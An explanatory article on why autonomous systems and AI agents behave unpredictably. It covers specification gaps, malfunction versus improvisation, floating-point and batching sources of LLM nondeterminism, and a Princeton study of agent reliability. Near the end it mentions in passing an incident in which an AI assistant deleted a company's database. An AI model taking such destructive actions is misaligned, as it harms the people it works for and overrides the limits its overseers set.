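# Unpredictable behaviour in AI systems that act in open contexts: telling improvisation from malfunction

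## What an open context is, and what counts as a malfunction

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that pursue a goal by choosing their own actions. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, and software agents that write code or manage customer accounts. Engineers build them for surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance, where they often do things their designers never planned. Some of these unplanned actions solve a problem the designers missed and others are errors, but the two can look the same to an observer.

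Suppose a small robot delivering groceries in a city comes to a collapsed scaffold that blocks the whole pavement. Its map shows no other route. The robot backs up, turns into the open forecourt of a church, crosses it at reduced speed and rejoins the pavement beyond the scaffold. The groceries arrive six minutes late. No engineer wrote an instruction about churches, and nobody at the company knew about the scaffold. Whether the robot did well depends on what its makers had asked for and on what process inside it produced the turn.

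### Automation and autonomy

A robot that could only stop at an obstacle and wait would be automated. The US Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) defines a system as automated if it follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation, and as autonomous if it can put together different courses of action and choose among them based on the situation. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) bases the same distinction on who decides how a goal is achieved. People tell an autonomous system what to achieve, and the system works out how. A robot in an assembly plant may run unattended and even intelligently, but the paper still classifies it as automated, because strict control of its surroundings lets engineers predict everything it will do.

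Usage of "autonomous" varies. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, count London's Docklands Light Railway as autonomous because it runs without human control, although barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system governs the trains. By the assembly-plant test, the railway would be automated. The two groups agree that problems start in surroundings that are complex and hard to predict. The word "agent" is also disputed. It commonly refers to an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps, in software or in the physical world. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues for a new definition.

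The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) explains in a short guide for non-specialists, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), that autonomous systems are valuable because they can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated, but that this ability also makes it hard to be confident about their behaviour. A customer who wants a robot to get the groceries past the scaffold has to accept that nobody can state its route beforehand. Autonomous systems are less predictable than ordinary machines, but Dstl also remarks that they tend to be much more predictable than humans.

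### Why nobody can write the context down

The scaffold is part of what *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) calls an open context. The paper comes from Bosch, the German car-parts maker, and is mainly about automated driving. An open context has infinitely many characteristics, possible interactions and effects, so no formal description of it can be complete. It also changes over time, and features that nobody has seen before can appear after the product is on sale.

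A longer list of obstacles would still be incomplete. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why designers will always fail to provide for some events, and each can apply to a robot on the pavement. Someone invents a new kind of scooter after the robot ships. The developers knew that scaffolds collapse but left the case out to save money, trusting passers-by to help. The company sells the robot in a city whose streets its engineers have never seen. Rain, roadworks and a school outing, each familiar, occur together for the first time, and no test method can cover all such combinations. A thief studies the robot to find a situation that its makers did not prepare for.

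Engineers usually respond to a newly discovered case by adding a function that handles it. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that each such function makes the vehicle more complex and works against the flexibility it needs to handle other rare cases. In real traffic, a few situations occur constantly, but there is an open long tail of rare ones, and new ones keep appearing.

Nobody can list the relevant features of a street without first knowing what will travel along it and why. Poddey and colleagues describe the problem as a triangle of purpose, context and realization (the thing actually built). In their example, the realization is a driving system, the purpose is driving itself on a motorway, and the context is German motorways by day. The three depend on one another. Metal structures beside the road matter to a car that uses radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant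 until someone fits a sensor that responds to it. Loose gravel on a church forecourt affects small wheels differently from large ones, and a jolt that does no harm to potatoes breaks eggs.

None of the three corners (context, purpose and realization) can be described completely. The context is endless, and the purpose rests on unstated expectations. Even the realization can't be fully described, because a complex machine's behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts and may differ from what its engineers expect.

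### What was stated and what was meant

Suppose the grocery company's specification has four lines. The robot shall bring the order to the customer's door. It shall follow the mapped route wherever that route is passable. It shall not exceed walking pace. It shall never enter the carriageway, the part of the road that cars use. These lines are the specified purpose, what the designers or users wrote down. The aimed purpose is what they actually wanted, including everything they never wrote down: that the eggs arrive whole, that nobody trips over the machine, that it does not roll through a funeral. (Poddey and colleagues call the written part the "intended" purpose, following the safety standards, in which "intended" means explicitly expressed.)

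More careful drafting narrows the gap between the two but does not remove it. People can usually say what a robot should do once they see the particular forecourt and mourners, but they cannot list every such setting beforehand. So they write in general terms, which can be read differently in different places. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which deals with AI agents that write software, calls this the requirement gap and traces it to omission, ambiguity, conflict or change. All four affect the lines above. The lines omit funerals, and "passable" may mean passable for the robot or for a person with a pram. The first line conflicts with the fourth when a door is on the far side of a street without a crossing. The council may also repaint a traffic lane as a cycle track, so that "carriageway" no longer covers what it did when the engineers chose the word.

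Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves the aimed purpose in its real surroundings. Dstl phrases verification as "did we build the thing right?" and validation as "did we build the right thing?"

The robot can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the engineers run a thousand trial trips past staged obstacles, and on every trip the robot keeps to walking pace, stays off the carriageway and reaches the door, so it passes verification. In a new district it then meets a scaffold with no forecourt beside it and goes round on a cycle track, against the oncoming bicycles, and two cyclists fall. The robot has still met all four lines of its specification, because its map lists cycle tracks separately from the carriageway.

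Poddey and colleagues locate the cause in what they call the deductive gap. Every step from the first idea to the finished product replaces something endless with something finite, as when a wish is put into a sentence, the sentence becomes a requirement, and the requirement becomes code. Each replacement is faithful only under certain assumptions, many of them unspoken. Here somebody assumed that ground outside the carriageway is for walking. The people who plan the tests tend to share the assumption, so they include no cycle tracks, and the thousand clean trips seem to confirm it. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it more harmful than a lack of evidence. They also imagine an all-knowing observer who could mark the exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable combinations of purpose, context and realization. Validation would then reduce to verification,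 since engineers could check each design against the boundary, but no such observer is available.

Writers on AI-made software have arrived at much the same division. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) identifies four gaps between what people want and what a program does in use. Verification against the specification closes only the gap between the specification and the program. The second gap is between the specification and the tests, and the paper proposes to address it by hiding the tests from the AI system that writes the program. The other two concern whether the specification says what people want and whether the assumed world resembles the real one. The paper does not claim to close these two, and leaves the first to human approval and the second to evidence gathered while the program runs. The cycle-track accident is a case of what *Reality Is the Final Verifier* calls false acceptance,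 in which the evaluation approves a product under its model of the world, but the product then violates what people wanted under some real condition.

### Four versions of the detour

With the two purposes apart, the story of the robot can take several endings, each with its own name.

In the first version, water has seeped into the depth camera. The camera reports a wall where the pavement is clear, so the robot detours through the church forecourt. This is a malfunction, a failure to behave as specified because something in the system is faulty. The robot has violated the second line of its specification, which requires it to follow the mapped route while that route is passable.

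In the second version, the cycle-track accident, every part worked. The cause was a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of the design or specification that causes bad behaviour although nothing is broken. The specification may omit something, as it did with the bicycles, or working parts may not perform well enough, as when an undamaged camera cannot pick out a thin chain across a gateway. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) formalises the distinction between malfunction and functional insufficiency for cars. The distinction matters for repair. A mechanic can replace a wet camera, and the other robots in the fleet probably don't have the same fault. An omission in the specification affects the whole fleet, so every robot will take the cycle track in the same situation. Poddey and colleagues stress that such insufficiencies are systematic, although they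 use "malfunctioning" more broadly, to include a system that runs as specified but misses its purpose.

For the third version, suppose a resident finds the robot upside down in a hedge. She can tell that it has failed the aimed purpose but not why. Until somebody reads the log, the right word is "error", which covers both malfunction and functional insufficiency.

In the fourth version, the story as first told, the scaffold is real, the forecourt is empty, the robot moves slowly and the eggs stay intact. This is improvisation, an unplanned departure that responds to the situation, serves the aimed purpose and stays within binding limits. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025), a position paper, ties improvisation to moments when existing norms and policies do not suffice for an unexpected challenge. That identifies the occasion for improvisation, but the robot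 on the cycle track faced the same kind of occasion and also produced a novel answer, so the definition needs the aimed purpose and the limits to tell the two cases apart. It also needs responsiveness, because the robot with the wet camera may have crossed the same forecourt at the same speed without responding to anything.

Improvisation is also called adaptive deviation. "Adaptive" is used here as in *Facing Complexity* (2011), to mean able to change behaviour when facing a perturbation, and it does not imply that the robot learned anything. (Some writers reserve "adaptation" for learning over time. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* does so, and classes an inspection drone's rerouting around obstacles as autonomy instead.) An "unplanned" act can still rely on preparation. Marron and colleagues describe a delivery vehicle in a factory yard whose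 narrow route is blocked by a large unknown object. The vehicle could look the object up, prod it gently, and then push it aside, pass around it or call for help. Its designers must have supplied the camera, the arm and some means of comparing the options, but they leave open which particular act the vehicle will perform.

These definitions are hard to apply to software. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish dysfunction from misfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when it does not or cannot do what it should, like a delivery robot with a dead motor. It misfunctions when it may do its job but at least occasionally has unintended and undesirable effects, like a robot that delivers the groceries but knocks over cyclists. Floridi and his colleagues argue that software as a type, meaning the program itself rather than one copy on one machine, can misfunction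 in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reconstruct the argument for a related claim, that every software failure without a hardware cause is a design error. They find that the argument rests on two presuppositions about software and its makers, one of which they call "complete control".

The dispute matters little for an ordinary programming error. If a reversed sign in the code sends the robot left when the specification requires right, the system contains a fault and the event is a malfunction in the sense above. Trained systems are harder to classify because, as Dstl observes, training data partly expresses the requirements. A neural network that faithfully reproduces a bad set of examples has arguably done what was specified, and there is no line of code to correct. Many errors of AI systems will therefore look more like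 functional insufficiencies than breakdowns.

### Repeatable and correct are separate questions

Repeatability and correctness are separate properties, though people often take erratic behaviour as a sign of a fault and steady behaviour as a sign that the system is working properly. Suppose the scaffold stays up for a fortnight and the robot passes it on ten trips. Its behaviour is repeatable if it does the same thing whenever the task and conditions appear to be the same, and correct if it serves the intended purpose within the binding limits. Behaviour can be both, neither, or only one of the two.

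| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable** | On all ten trips the robot crosses the empty forecourt slowly and delivers. | On all ten trips it takes the cycle track against the traffic. |
| **Not repeatable** | It crosses the forecourt on some trips and uses a footpath behind the church on others. Both are safe, and every order arrives. | It takes the cycle track on some trips and on others parks across a fire exit until someone carries it away. |

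The robot at the top right would do very well on a consistency test. The one at the bottom left would worry an engineer who compared its tracks, but no customer has reason to complain.

Repeatability also differs from determinism, which means that identical inputs always give identical outputs. *Extended Creativity* (2025) sorts systems into levels and separates deterministic systems that adapt their behaviour to conditions, using a consistent internal logic, from systems whose output itself varies. A deterministic robot may still take the forecourt on Monday and the footpath on Tuesday because a parked van has shifted a shadow. The shadow changes the robot's camera images, even though the two mornings look the same to a person on the pavement.

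A system can also behave correctly by luck. Poddey and colleagues distinguish what developers expect of a system, what it actually does, and what would be valid, meaning free of unreasonable risk (they hold that no complex system in an open context is ever free of all risk). Some systems depart from their developers' expectations but are valid by chance. For example, a robot might always keep off cycle tracks, and its engineers might credit its map, when in fact its camera mistakes the raised kerb beside the track for a wall. Tests would keep seeming to confirm the engineers' explanation until the council lowered the kerb. Poddey and colleagues warn that unless somebody monitors the underlying assumption, such a system can become invalid without anyone noticing until there is a serious loss. This is one reason why work on assured autonomy, such as *Assured Autonomy* (2020), treats an argument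 for trusting a system as applying only to the context it was made for.

### Fixed rules in an open context

An open context can still have fixed limits. The situations on the pavement are unlimited, but the speed limit and the ban on entering the carriageway apply in all of them. The Defense Science Board includes such limits in its account of autonomy, which results when somebody delegates a decision to an entity that may act "within specific boundaries". Engineers can also check whether a system stays within these boundaries. Dstl finds statements of the form "the system should always" or "the system should never" particularly valuable where the full range of good behaviour cannot be described.

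Deciding which rules deserve that status takes judgement. Marron and colleagues point out that many constraints bend in practice: drivers in the wrong lane negotiate their way out of it, and people in a queue let someone in a hurry go first. The rule about the mapped route was one of these, and the robot would have been useless at the scaffold if the company had made it absolute. Even a rule as cautious as "when in doubt, stop" has to take location into account. In Dstl's example, a stationary vehicle is safe in a parking bay but in great danger on a level crossing.

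A fixed rule is also only as reliable as the robot's ability to apply its terms. The robot can keep to walking pace by measuring its own wheel speed, whatever is in the street. But to follow a rule to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian, which Leahy and colleagues use as an illustration, it must first recognise the pedestrian, who may be in a wheelchair, in carnival costume or half hidden behind scaffolding. Applying this rule is therefore an open-ended task, even though its wording never changes.

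## Why a language model gives different answers to the same prompt

The delivery robot that took the forecourt on Monday and the footpath on Tuesday had a different camera image each morning. By contrast, a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can give different answers even when its user types the same words and turns off every deliberate source of chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measures this variation and traces it to the arithmetic used to run the model.

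The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 completions gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. When the company replaced some of the model's arithmetic routines and repeated the test, all 1,000 texts were identical.

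### Sampling and temperature

At each step a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a lower-scoring token. The software divides every score by the temperature, takes the exponential of each result and scales these so that they add up to 1. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 would give 88% and 12%.

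As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%. At exactly zero, the software skips sampling and takes the token with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding, and in theory it gives the same text for the same prompt every time. Thinking Machines Lab ran its 1,000 completions at temperature zero, so the 80 different texts must have come from differences in the scores between runs, not from sampling.

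### Why the order of additions changes a sum

Each score is the result of a very large number of multiplications and additions. Computers do these in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. In a format that keeps three significant digits, 1230 + 4 comes out as 1230, because the exact result, 1234, has one digit too many.

With rounding, the total of 1230, 4, 4 and 4 depends on the order of addition. Adding from left to right gives 1234 at each step, which rounds back to 1230, so the total is 1230. Adding in pairs gives 1230 for the first pair and 8 for the second, and their sum, 1238, rounds to 1240. The exact answer is 1242, but neither calculation contains a mistake.

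The order of addition also changes results in the formats that language models use. Many models compute in BF16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078, the next number above 1 that BF16 can hold. If the 1 comes second, rounding removes each small number separately and the total is exactly 1. In the more precise 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

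### Why other people's requests change the order

A company that serves a language model to many users processes their requests in batches, because graphics processors (GPUs) work most efficiently when they do many calculations at once. Kernels, the routines that carry out single operations on a GPU, divide the work differently depending on the batch size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processing units and a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the kernel splits its row so that both units have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three other users' requests are present, there are four rows, so each unit takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each from left to right. With 1230, 4, 4 and 4 in the three-digit format, the request gets 1240 when it is alone and 1230 with the others present.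 The other requests affect the result only by changing the order of the additions.

The batch size depends on how busy the server is and can change from one token to the next as requests arrive and finish. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server may still be deterministic, since the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But each user controls only one of those requests, so to that user the results vary for no visible reason. The company considers the changing batch size the main cause of variation in nearly all language-model services, including those that run on other kinds of processor.

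Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and each sub-network can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of sub-networks for one user's token can therefore also depend on the other text in the batch.

A GPU runs thousands of small computations at once, but the standard libraries normally combine their partial sums in a fixed order when computing the next token's scores from a prompt. Some kernels do add each result to a shared total as soon as it is ready, which leaves the order of the additions to chance, but this computation normally contains none of them. Thinking Machines Lab makes this point in correcting a widely repeated explanation, quoted from Yuan and colleagues, that attributes the different answers to parallel threads finishing in a different order. The company multiplied the same two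 large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time.

Rerunning a computation on a GPU does not always give exactly the same result. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on GH200 processors an immediate rerun of the same computation matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions. The cause was one attention routine in cuDNN, a library from the chip-maker Nvidia, and disabling it made reruns identical. Most software in common use does give exactly repeatable results on a GPU, but an operator has to check this for a particular installation.

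### How one flipped word changes the rest

Rounding differences are usually far too small to change which token has the highest score, but they can when two candidates are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs on the same question. In one run, the leading candidates were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the two answers continued with different words.

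The model then computes the next token from text that includes the chosen one, so the two runs now have different inputs, and the differences between them are no longer tiny. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 350 requests run one at a time with the same requests run in ordinary changing batches, with 512 tokens of output each. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some outputs matched throughout. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no matching tokens before the next one. The Feynman completions also split repeatedly. At the 103rd token 992 of them agreed, but no complete text occurred more than 78 times.

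When a model words its response differently, the final answer is often the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The load changed Qwen3-30B-A3B's text on 790 problems but its final answer on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. The models' overall scores barely changed.

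A changed token is more likely to alter the final answer when the chain of reasoning is long. Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 set-ups that differed in batch size and in the type and number of GPUs. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16, and of zero in FP32. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. A model of similar size without the long reasoning varied by less than 2 points.

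### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. These kernels are slower because they use one fixed method even when another would be faster. In a separate speed test with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

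Other groups have since reduced the slowdown that comes with making answers repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* appeared the same month and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. This mode was 34% slower than the normal one on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues found that when 11 requests shared a GPU and only one needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed down all 11, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their system generates text at full speed, then rechecks the tokens of requests that need repeatable answers in blocks of fixed size and discards any that do not match. It produced 911 tokens a second in the same situation.

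Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and add dummy entries to each batch during generation to keep the batch size constant. Xin and colleagues also keep fast kernels, but fix in advance the few settings through which the batch affects which kernel is used. In their tests, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another popular serving program. The developers measured their own system, which was tuned for each workload, but the results suggest that speed is becoming a weaker reason to accept the variation.

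A language model's results may still vary in a mode labelled "deterministic". Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang under several changes that users cannot see, including whether the software processed text in one pass or token by token. With Llama-3.1-8B, most configurations gave matching results in every comparison, but with Gemma3-4B, every configuration of both programs failed some comparisons of every kind. Qin and colleagues also built an engine with a machine-checked proof of its determinism, and its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

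Such guarantees also have conditions. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only if the model, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model across GPUs stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* removes the last condition by fixing the order of additions both within and between GPUs. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports the same dependence on the batch in programs that generate images from text, with no evaluated fix known at the time.

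The Chinese developer DeepSeek used batch-invariant kernels in both training and running its model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). But in vLLM, the operator has to switch batch invariance on, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page. A customer of a hosted service may not know whether the operator uses batch invariance.

### What still varies when the arithmetic is fixed

Even repeatable arithmetic guarantees the same output only when the complete input is the same. An agent's complete input includes much more than the user's instruction, and several parts of it can change between runs.

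| What differs | Example | What an engineer must keep to repeat the run |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sampling | The temperature is above zero, so the software draws among the likely tokens. | The sampling settings and the seed, the number that starts the random draw |
| The model | The provider replaces the model behind an unchanged product name. | The exact version, and access to it |
| Stored memory | The software adds notes from earlier conversations to the prompt. | The full text that reached the model |
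| Surroundings | A web page, a price or a file has changed since the first run. | The result of every search and every file read |
| Other agents | A second program edits the same file or takes the last delivery slot. | The content and order of the other program's actions |
| Sensors and timing | A robot's camera image is noisier, or arrives a few milliseconds later. | The raw sensor data, with exact times |

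Sampling is the easiest of these to control. A computer's random draws come from a formula, so the same seed can reproduce them, and LMSYS added a seed for each request to SGLang for this purpose. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs in SGLang's deterministic mode still changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used a different sampling method.

Stored memory is harder to notice because it can change while nobody is using the system. In the usual design, described in *MemCode* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the software saves past interactions, searches them when a new question arrives and inserts what it finds into the model's prompt. The paper's own version also merges and updates its saved facts in the background. If a user asks the same question before and after such an update, the model may receive two different prompts.

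Even a complete log may not let engineers replay a robot's whole run. They can feed the delivery robot's recorded camera images back into its software and check whether it makes the same first turn. But if the software now turns left where it originally turned right, the rest of the recording is useless, because it shows the street along the original route.

Small chances of variation add up over a long task. Suppose that at each of 50 steps an agent has a 1% chance of leaving the path it took on its first run. The chance that it never does so is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the second run has about a 39% chance of following a different path. Over 200 steps, that chance rises to 87%. The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and independent of the others. In practice, the risk is concentrated at steps where two options are nearly tied, so the real growth has to be measured on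 whole agents. A different path may also lead to the same result.

### What determinism is good for

Suppose the grocery company also runs a software agent that handles refunds, and the agent pays the wrong customer. If the company has logged the agent's complete input and the arithmetic is deterministic, its engineers can rerun the case and get the same wrong payment. They can then change one thing at a time. If they remove a note that the agent had retrieved from memory and the refund goes to the right customer, the note was part of the cause. Without determinism, the refund might have gone to the right customer on the second run even with the note, so the engineers would need many runs with the note and many without it to learn the same thing.

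Gond and colleagues list tasks that need exact repetition, including safety audits, regression tests (checks that an update has not broken something that worked before) and the search for bugs that appear only in certain batches. Xin and colleagues add that an outsider with the same set-up could rerun a request to confirm that a provider's output is genuine.

Developers also want determinism for training. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by practising on its own answers, and often one program generates the answers while another computes the improvements. If the two programs round numbers differently, the second assigns slightly wrong probabilities to the first one's answers. Xin and colleagues repeated a training recipe known to fail for this reason. With standard software, the model's reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps, and with matching arithmetic it rose to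 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab kept a similar run stable without exact matching by adding a correction term.

Determinism does not make a model's answers correct, just as repeatability did not make the robot's cycle-track detour safe. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce outputs that differ from those the model should produce. On the school mathematics problems in *Detent*, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.6% in SGLang's deterministic mode and between 93.7% and 94.0% in the standard mode, a difference well within the margin of error. Fixing the order of additions determines which of many possible texts appears, but it does not make the best one more likely.

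A single repeatable run can also give evaluators false confidence, because it hides how close the model came to giving a different answer. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend averaging many sampled runs and reporting error bars where the budget allows, and using FP32 arithmetic where it allows only one run. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that deterministic inference should not be a goal, because variability is essential to how these models work. That objection is weaker against systems such as *LLM-42*, which let users request determinism only for tasks that need it, such as an audit.

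Determinism also does not make a system stable when its input changes slightly. Adding a full stop to the Feynman prompt makes it a different prompt, and none of the guarantees discussed here cover the model's response to it. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, argue that this is a structural weakness of agents that work from a written log of past events. Two logs can contain the same evidence in a different order or wording, and so justify the same decision, but the model may act differently on each because the texts differ. The argument is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens. With a deterministic refund agent, a replay would reproduce last night's error exactly, but the same complaint from another customer, in slightly different words, could still have a different outcome.

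## How much AI agents vary when a task is repeated

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University imagine an airline's customer-service agent that gets the same refund request five times under the same policy, approving it three times and refusing it twice. They use this case to explain why an agent's average score is not enough to tell whether a company can depend on it. They also had agents repeat whole tasks and measured how much the results, steps and costs differed. A single run can include dozens of model calls, searches and database changes, so a rounding difference in one call can change whether the agent approves a refund.

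### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

The group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatically checked results. In τ-bench, the agent works at an airline's service desk, where it talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, and changes bookings or pays refunds. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. GAIA consists of questions with short factual answers that take several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation to find. The group used 165 GAIA tasks but only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

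Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed that setting. In separate runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. After each task, they also asked the agents how confident they were, and they had a language model check the records for broken rules. They used these results to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

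| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instructions use different words |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
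| Safety | How many tasks the agent finishes without breaking a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### Scoring whether the outcome repeats

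Let p be the share of an agent's runs of a task that succeed. The agent's outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no result. Consistency is therefore 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half of them succeed. The agent's overall score is its mean consistency across all tasks.

The formula gives (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 for a success rate of 0.9, 0 for a rate of 0.5, and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for a rate of 0.1. An agent that fails nine times in ten therefore gets the same consistency score as one that succeeds nine times in ten. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, like the delivery robot that took the cycle track on all ten trips.

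Outcome consistency can differ between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first has an outcome consistency of 1 and the second has 0.04. A company can find out which tasks the first agent handles and give it only those, but it can't do this with the second, which is equally likely to fail on any task.

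A small number of runs makes an agent look steadier than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 for consistency, but five runs cannot split evenly. A three-to-two split scores 0.04, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and sometimes all five runs agree by luck. Such an agent would score 0.2 on average with five runs per task, and 0.33 with three.

*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Those figures came from a formula, set out in Princeton's *Methodology*, that scored any task with mixed results as zero, whether the agent had succeeded in one of five runs or four. Readers spotted the mistake and are thanked in the final paper, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

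### Accuracy rose faster than consistency

The study's main finding is that, over two years of new models, accuracy improved greatly but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the scores of two OpenAI models released about four months apart.

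| Score on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Predictability | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

These numbers fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks better than five. If there were three, successful runs rose from 47 to 62 out of 78, but the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from six to five. Overall reliability improved more than that, with its distance from a perfect score shrinking by about 40%, compared with a 48% fall in failed runs. Most of that gain came from predictability, so the lag for this pair of models was mainly in consistency.

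We should expect some lag because of how the score works. An agent that cannot do a task fails every time and scores 1. A better model that succeeds on half its attempts scores 0, and the score recovers only when success becomes nearly certain. This may partly explain why smaller models in the study were often at least as consistent as larger ones. It may also be, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest, that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

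Consistency also depends on the environment. GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 for overall consistency on τ-bench and 0.61 on what appears to be GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. τ-bench is a closed simulation with a fixed set of tools, while GAIA has the agent use the internet, where pages change and there are many places to look. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability is harder to achieve in unstructured environments, though they add that the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in other ways.

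Most models handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but several lost accuracy when the same instruction was reworded. The newer models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail, so a user would get little warning before an error.

One objection to the conclusion that reliability needs separate work is that a sufficiently accurate agent is automatically reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it. They also concede in their blog post that a straight-line projection of their results would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe the projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The evidence is also narrow, covering two benchmarks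 with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of real incidents, including an AI assistant's deletion of a company's database, but they made this argument after the incidents and did not test it on the systems involved.

### The chance that every run succeeds

A company that lets an agent work unsupervised needs to know how often the agent will complete a series of tasks without a failure. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k runs succeed is pᵏ. An agent with a 90% success rate would then have about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of completing eight runs without a failure.

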